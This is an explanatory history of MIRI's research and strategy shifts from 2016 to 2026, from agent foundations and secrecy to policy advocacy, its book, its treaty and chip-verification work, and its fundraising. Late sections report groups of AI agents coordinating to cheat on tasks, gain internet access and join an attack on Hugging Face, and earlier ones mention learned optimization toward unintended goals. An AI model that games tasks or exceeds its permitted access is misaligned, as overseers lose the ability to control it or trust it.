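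Two pieces of work from 2020 went further. Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" treat the boundary between an agent and its surroundings as one of several ways to divide up a situation, rather than as fixed. "Infra-Bayesianism", by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, describes how to reason when the true world may not be among the possibilities one can consider, which is AIXI's position in any world that contains it. MIRI considered these its most interesting public work of the year, but both were frameworks for further research. At the end of the five years, MIRI had a good theory of logical uncertainty in the long run and several partial accounts of the rest, but no complete definition of an ideal agent.

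### The machine-learning agenda

In May 2016 half of MIRI's team, led by Taylor, began work on "value alignment for advanced machine learning systems". This was the closest MIRI came to the second approach in the 2015 plan, and it started without the $6 million. The team worked on the assumption that AGI might come soon and might not be much better understood than deep learning was then. One problem on the agenda was how to train a learning system to do good things using human feedback.

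This answered part of Wei Dai's objection, and Open Philanthropy named it as a reason to hope that MIRI's research would improve. The agenda had little time to show results. Taylor and LaVictoire, two of the few people working on it, left in 2017, which can't have helped. Open Philanthropy considered Taylor the only person at MIRI with much hands-on experience of machine learning. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) says MIRI reduced its focus on the agenda that year because the problems had proved "less obviously tractable" than its other work.

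MIRI's most important later work on machine learning was partly done by outside researchers. Evan Hubinger, then a MIRI intern, wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) with Garrabrant and three external collaborators. It concerns the danger that training might produce an AI that pursues a different goal from the one its makers trained it for. MIRI was delighted with the research the paper prompted elsewhere, and Garrabrant ranked it with "Embedded Agency" as an account of the main difficulties.

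### New research directions

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that senior staff had come to think AGI was more likely to arrive early. They continued agent foundations research but put their hopes in a new set of projects based on ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares.

The most ambitious project was to replace gradient descent, the method behind deep learning. A program measures a neural network's errors, slightly adjusts the network's many numbers to reduce those errors, and repeats. The method works on a huge range of tasks, but nobody designs the resulting reasoning, which is hard to inspect. Soares (2018) thought an AGI built this way would be too opaque to align. MIRI wanted a similarly broad method that people could understand from the start, even if it was slower and less convenient. It also wanted to find parts of thinking that a program could carry out transparently,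 and to explore deeper alignment problems in software.

The staff wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language with close links to type theory. Good engineers from many backgrounds could do this work, whereas agent foundations had needed a rare kind of mathematician, so MIRI could set a more ambitious hiring goal. Soares noted that at least one of the projects drew heavily on alternatives he had considered in 2015. But he called the new work "quite contiguous" with agent foundations, so it departed less from that research than the independent second team MIRI had proposed to donors would have.

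He described the purpose of both programmes as "deconfusion", or becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. Like the best mathematicians of 1700, he had been confused about infinity at ten, but by twenty he no longer was, because he could learn the better concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. He valued logical induction for the same reason, as the first sensible theory of probabilities for mathematical facts that anyone had been able to write down. By his own account, though, this kind of progress was visible mostly through abstract arguments, with few practical demonstrations. Outsiders would need to see the arguments to judge it.

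### Keeping the research private

According to the same post, MIRI had made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", so most results would stay internal unless it decided to release them.

One of Soares's reasons was that alignment research might help people build dangerous AI sooner. He thought MIRI should spread its insights widely if they were like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds. This makes errors easier to control but doesn't speed anything up. However, insights like probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, might be dangerous to share. Nobody could tell in advance which kind MIRI would find. Dai had raised this risk in 2015, and Soares had judged it worth taking.

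The other reasons were about speed. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they hadn't checked, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussion private. Explaining half-formed ideas took time, and few outsiders seemed to benefit.

Soares acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to attract and assess recruits, reduce feedback from visitors and other researchers, and leave donors with less to judge it by. Researchers elsewhere would lose the benefit of its insights. Secrecy also brought social drawbacks and extra administration. He expected to offset some of the recruitment problem and to bear most of the other drawbacks "in full".

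Readers were divided in the comments under Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), the LessWrong version of the announcement. One thought the policy was very bad for building a research field but sensible for an organisation concerned only with its own progress. Another pointed out that future researchers were learning the subject from MIRI's papers. A doctoral student working on related problems expected to waste time rediscovering what MIRI already knew.

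The policy reversed the 2015 aims of publishing more and engaging with academia. MIRI had started on both. In 2016 its researchers and associates had two papers at a leading AI conference, and *The Journal of Philosophy* later accepted a decision theory paper by Soares and Ben Levinstein. But in October 2016 Soares already thought MIRI had spent too long writing up results that year. By 2018 he was putting little time into papers, and complained that the field of AI had no venue for results whose main point was that the researchers were now less confused.

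### "Largely failed"

Because of the policy, outsiders could follow the new projects only through MIRI's brief progress reports. In its review of 2018, MIRI called progress "steady and significant", though considerably slower than it would have liked. In December 2019 Soares was disappointed by how few exciting results there were, but expected some before long. A year later MIRI (2020) published his statement that the attempt to find new foundations for AI had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

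Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. MIRI stopped partly because the work was moving too slowly, given how soon he thought AGI might arrive and how difficult he thought alignment was. Some staff left, others tried to rescue the projects, and others began looking for something new. Soares still had some hope for the underlying theory, and MIRI's research leaders remained pessimistic about most of the alternatives other groups were pursuing.

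The admission was candid, but because the technical details were private, researchers outside MIRI could not work out which of Soares's three explanations was right or learn which approaches to avoid.

Five years later, in a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee said they personally considered agent foundations a clear success, with many ideas that had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. The employee also thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Those dates overlap only with the end of the projects that began in 2017, so the remark may also cover what MIRI tried next. The praise for agent foundations is compatible with the doubts of 2016. Open Philanthropy's advisers had asked whether the work would make AI safer, and ideas can become influential without doing that.

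## Why did MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research?

MIRI's leaders came to believe that nobody would solve alignment before someone built a superintelligence. In 2023 they also saw signs that governments might be willing to stop anyone from building one. In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research.

### Two years without a plan

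After Soares conceded in December 2020 that the main research effort had largely failed, MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a replacement. It kept its agent foundations team at the same size, continued some of the 2017 projects on a smaller scale, and helped set up a shared office for other safety groups, such as Redwood Research. The staff also debated with alignment researchers elsewhere and wrote up the views behind their decisions.

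Those views were bleak. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out "through hard work alone". On 1 April 2022 he announced in a post that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but its opening claim that humanity was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard" was serious.

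MIRI changed its priorities partly because its own research had failed, and partly because its leaders thought that researchers everywhere understood far too little about aligning a system smarter than themselves. They thought most of the field was either working on other problems or making assumptions that left out the hard parts. They considered it a mistake either to give up or to keep adding hopeful assumptions until a plan seemed to work.

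### A new chief executive

In October 2023 MIRI announced that Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, had become chief executive after a trial that began in February. Soares became president. MIRI described the change largely as formalising how it already worked, with Bourgon running daily operations and Soares focusing on strategy and research. Soares added that morale had been low and that he had seen few hopeful paths in recent years. Growing public awareness of AI had since opened political possibilities, and he thought Bourgon was better placed to use them.

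A reader asked why low morale should be a reason to confirm the status quo. Bourgon replied that Soares had still been in charge and had strongly influenced MIRI's culture. Soares and Yudkowsky had both lost hope in the research they cared about most, and they showed their despair openly. Bourgon thought it had been rough for the staff to see this in both their chief executive and their founder, and he hoped to do better at rallying them.

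Soares stayed on the board, which Bourgon did not join, and kept a central role in setting strategy. Yudkowsky became the board's chair. The three men disagreed about which technical research was most promising, so the board gave each of them a budget to fund his own choices. MIRI also hired Lisa Thiergart to manage research and Gretta Duleba, a former Google engineering manager, to manage communications.

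### The case for a halt

Bourgon set out the new strategy in January 2024, starting from the judgement that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected. It now seemed more plausible that someone could build a dangerous AGI with few or no new algorithmic ideas. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was that AGI was 9 years away. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person said 52.

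MIRI had previously put more hope in a technical solution than in a treaty, as Soares had in 2015, because a treaty would be hard to agree and enforce. Events in 2023 led MIRI to put more hope in a treaty. In March, *TIME* published an article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When Bourgon attended a US Senate forum on AI, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking the participants how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

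MIRI therefore set out to raise the chance that the major governments would agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood the technology far better and could keep it away from malicious or careless users. If governments were not ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal powers and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later. This groundwork could help if an AI disaster short of extinction changed politicians' minds.

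Research would continue at a lower priority. Soares and Yudkowsky were more pessimistic about it than some of their colleagues. They thought people should enhance human intelligence, for instance by running human minds as software, before attempting alignment at all.

MIRI described its policy efforts as "very unlikely to save us" but preferred them because every other plan it knew of looked worse. The evidence from 2023 is strong enough to support that modest claim. It showed that people would listen, although a widely read article and a senator's question are far less than a treaty that can shut down data centres. MIRI's case depends much more on its pessimism about research, which several critics disputed.

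### The critics

Thiergart, the new research manager, disagreed in a footnote to the strategy. She accepted that pushing for regulation could help in the short term, but thought MIRI could contribute more through research after that. She thought government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies still needed technical arguments about the risk, ideally backed by experiments, and that philosophical arguments aimed at the public would not meet that need. She wanted MIRI to hire more experimental researchers and to help work out how regulators could measure safety. She also expected more from influencing companies and academics than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. The update contains no reply to her, though MIRI later took up part of her proposal by doing technical work for policymakers.

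A commenter on LessWrong thought someone might still solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner. By the commenter's estimate, only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The commenter compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether, a substance thought to carry light, because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest. Progress came quickly after Einstein dropped that idea. On this view, MIRI had mistaken the limits of its own concepts for the difficulty of the problem, and the remedy was to support more people with different concepts.

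The example of Einstein, like Soares's 2015 list of successful pioneers, gives no reason to expect a breakthrough before a deadline. But because so few people had tried, the commenter's argument is a reason not to be very confident that none will come.

Wei Dai, who had questioned Soares in 2015, also thought MIRI was overconfident. Yudkowsky had written, in a remark quoted under MIRI's update, that 30 to 50 years of hard work would not be enough without enhanced intelligence. Dai recalled arguing in 2011 that MIRI was too sure it could solve alignment quickly, and now suspected it was too sure of the opposite. Dai put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about 50%, and the chance of disaster even if alignment succeeded at about the same. Dai thought those odds more than justified a pause, but objected to how MIRI argued for one. If MIRI told everyone that alignment was extremely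 hard and AI companies then appeared to make progress, even illusory progress, MIRI would lose its credibility, and other people calling for a pause might lose theirs too.

A user called orthonormal replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. A member of MIRI's staff agreed, and added that politicians did not have to accept that a solution was generations away, and could more easily check that the problem was unsolved and that experts disagreed about how to solve it. This answers half of Dai's worry well, since an argument based on expert disagreement can still hold after some apparent progress. But other campaigners could still lose trust because of a message they hadn't chosen.

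Seth Herd, another writer on alignment, argued in *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us* that researchers who think alignment is feasible will contradict MIRI in public, so the two messages will partly cancel out. As a compromise, Herd proposed working hard on alignment while slowing AI down as much as possible.

In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI reported that several people had advised it to be more diplomatic and to save its credibility for when it mattered. MIRI kept its message blunt, partly because many other organisations were already taking the diplomatic approach.

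### The book

By August 2025 Soares was much more focused on "awareness raising" than on research, as he told the reporter for *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025). The next month he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow an AI through training rather than designing it, so a superintelligence made by today's methods would have goals that nobody intended and would almost certainly kill everyone in pursuing them. They conclude that no company or country should build one.

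The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Its endorsers included Yoshua Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. In his blog post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson urged readers to take the book seriously and admitted that he had failed to see as far ahead as its authors.

Reviewers disagreed, often about the authors' certainty. The *Guardian*'s critic, in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), pointed out that many predictions of catastrophe had failed, including Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but allowed that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right. A sympathetic reviewer on LessWrong, in *Book Review*, was less confident than the authors but thought their thesis was probably true, and that this was reason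 enough not to build a superintelligence. Kraus, writing for the national security site Lawfare, considered the case unsettled.

Transformer's *Book Review* was harsher. Yudkowsky had once introduced two of DeepMind's founders to their first major investor, helping to start the race he now wanted to end. The reviewer hoped for a book that would shock governments into action but decided that this one would not.

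MIRI also wanted governments to act, but there is little evidence of progress on that. In late 2025 MIRI reported that its meetings with policymakers had become more productive and that members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026. MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence.

### Working out the details of a halt

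MIRI's technical governance team studies how governments could stop the race to superintelligence and check that everyone had stopped. Training an advanced model takes many specialised chips, so one of the team's first questions was whether inspectors could monitor them. The team helped write a draft treaty that was published with the book, then developed it into a fuller draft of an international agreement. Its next task was to identify laws that legislators could pass now, such as a requirement for tamper-proof devices that record how a chip is used.

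Aaron Scher, one of the team's researchers, has also spoken about verification to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, and Bourgon has testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. In 2026 MIRI published a memo collecting statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures in favour of international cooperation on AI. The memo addresses the common objection that rivals would not join a halt. But official statements are easy to make, and they are better evidence that China would join talks than that it would accept inspections.

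By the end of 2025, alignment had become a minor part of MIRI's work, though MIRI said it still supported "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". Its projected budget for 2026 was about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research. The research figure included most of the governance work, so less than $2.3 million was for alignment.

### Who paid for it

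In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, which tested whether donors would support the new strategy. It had spent about $7.1 million that year and expected to have $10 million left. It set a goal of $6 million to bring that to $16 million, enough for two years. A MIRI employee told potential donors that the organization's past was a poor guide to its next projects, because it planned to try things it had never done.

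MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports a final total of $3.4 million. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, matched $1.6 million of it. More than half of the donors were new, though returning donors gave 62% of the money.

In early 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to meet the rest of the fundraiser's goal, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together they gave nearly four times as much as the fundraiser had raised. MIRI's reserves roughly tripled, and it could hire with more confidence.

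### Late 2026

The public interest that encouraged MIRI in 2023 did not last. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's 2026 podcast episode with Soares, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, starts from the observation that people had begun using AI for work and school and had stopped discussing extinction.

That July, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recounted how groups of agents had coordinated to cheat on tasks and gain access to the internet. The attack is good evidence for the book's claim that developers can't reliably control what they train, but much weaker evidence for its claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic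 and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

In November, MIRI began its largest appeal to the general public, *Do not accept*, a website and short film that present the risks of AI as terms and conditions that companies have signed everyone up to. Visitors to the site can refuse by adding their names. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) reported plans to show the film in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York.

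rcc doubted that it would persuade newcomers. The film shows that extinction would be terrible, which nobody disputes, but doesn't explain why superintelligence would cause it. Caleb Biddulph replied that many people respond better to emotion first and arguments later. Herd thought any advertising was better than none, because its absence suggests that few people care. But the missing explanation is the part of MIRI's case that reviewers of the book found hardest to accept, so the film leaves the most difficult work to the website.

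Soares has remained pessimistic. In an interview reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026), he put the chance that humanity has less than ten years left at more than 50%. He had stopped paying into his 401(k) about ten years earlier. He did not consider the outcome inevitable, and the Hugging Face attack had given him some hope because it demonstrated part of his argument to the public without, as far as anyone knew, doing lasting harm.

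He wanted countries to treat superintelligence as at least as serious a threat as nuclear weapons. He could imagine supporting air strikes on data centres in Canada if developers there were trying to build a superintelligence and had a real chance of succeeding. Asked what he would do with an unlimited budget, he said he would buy the chip supply chain and cut off the supply.
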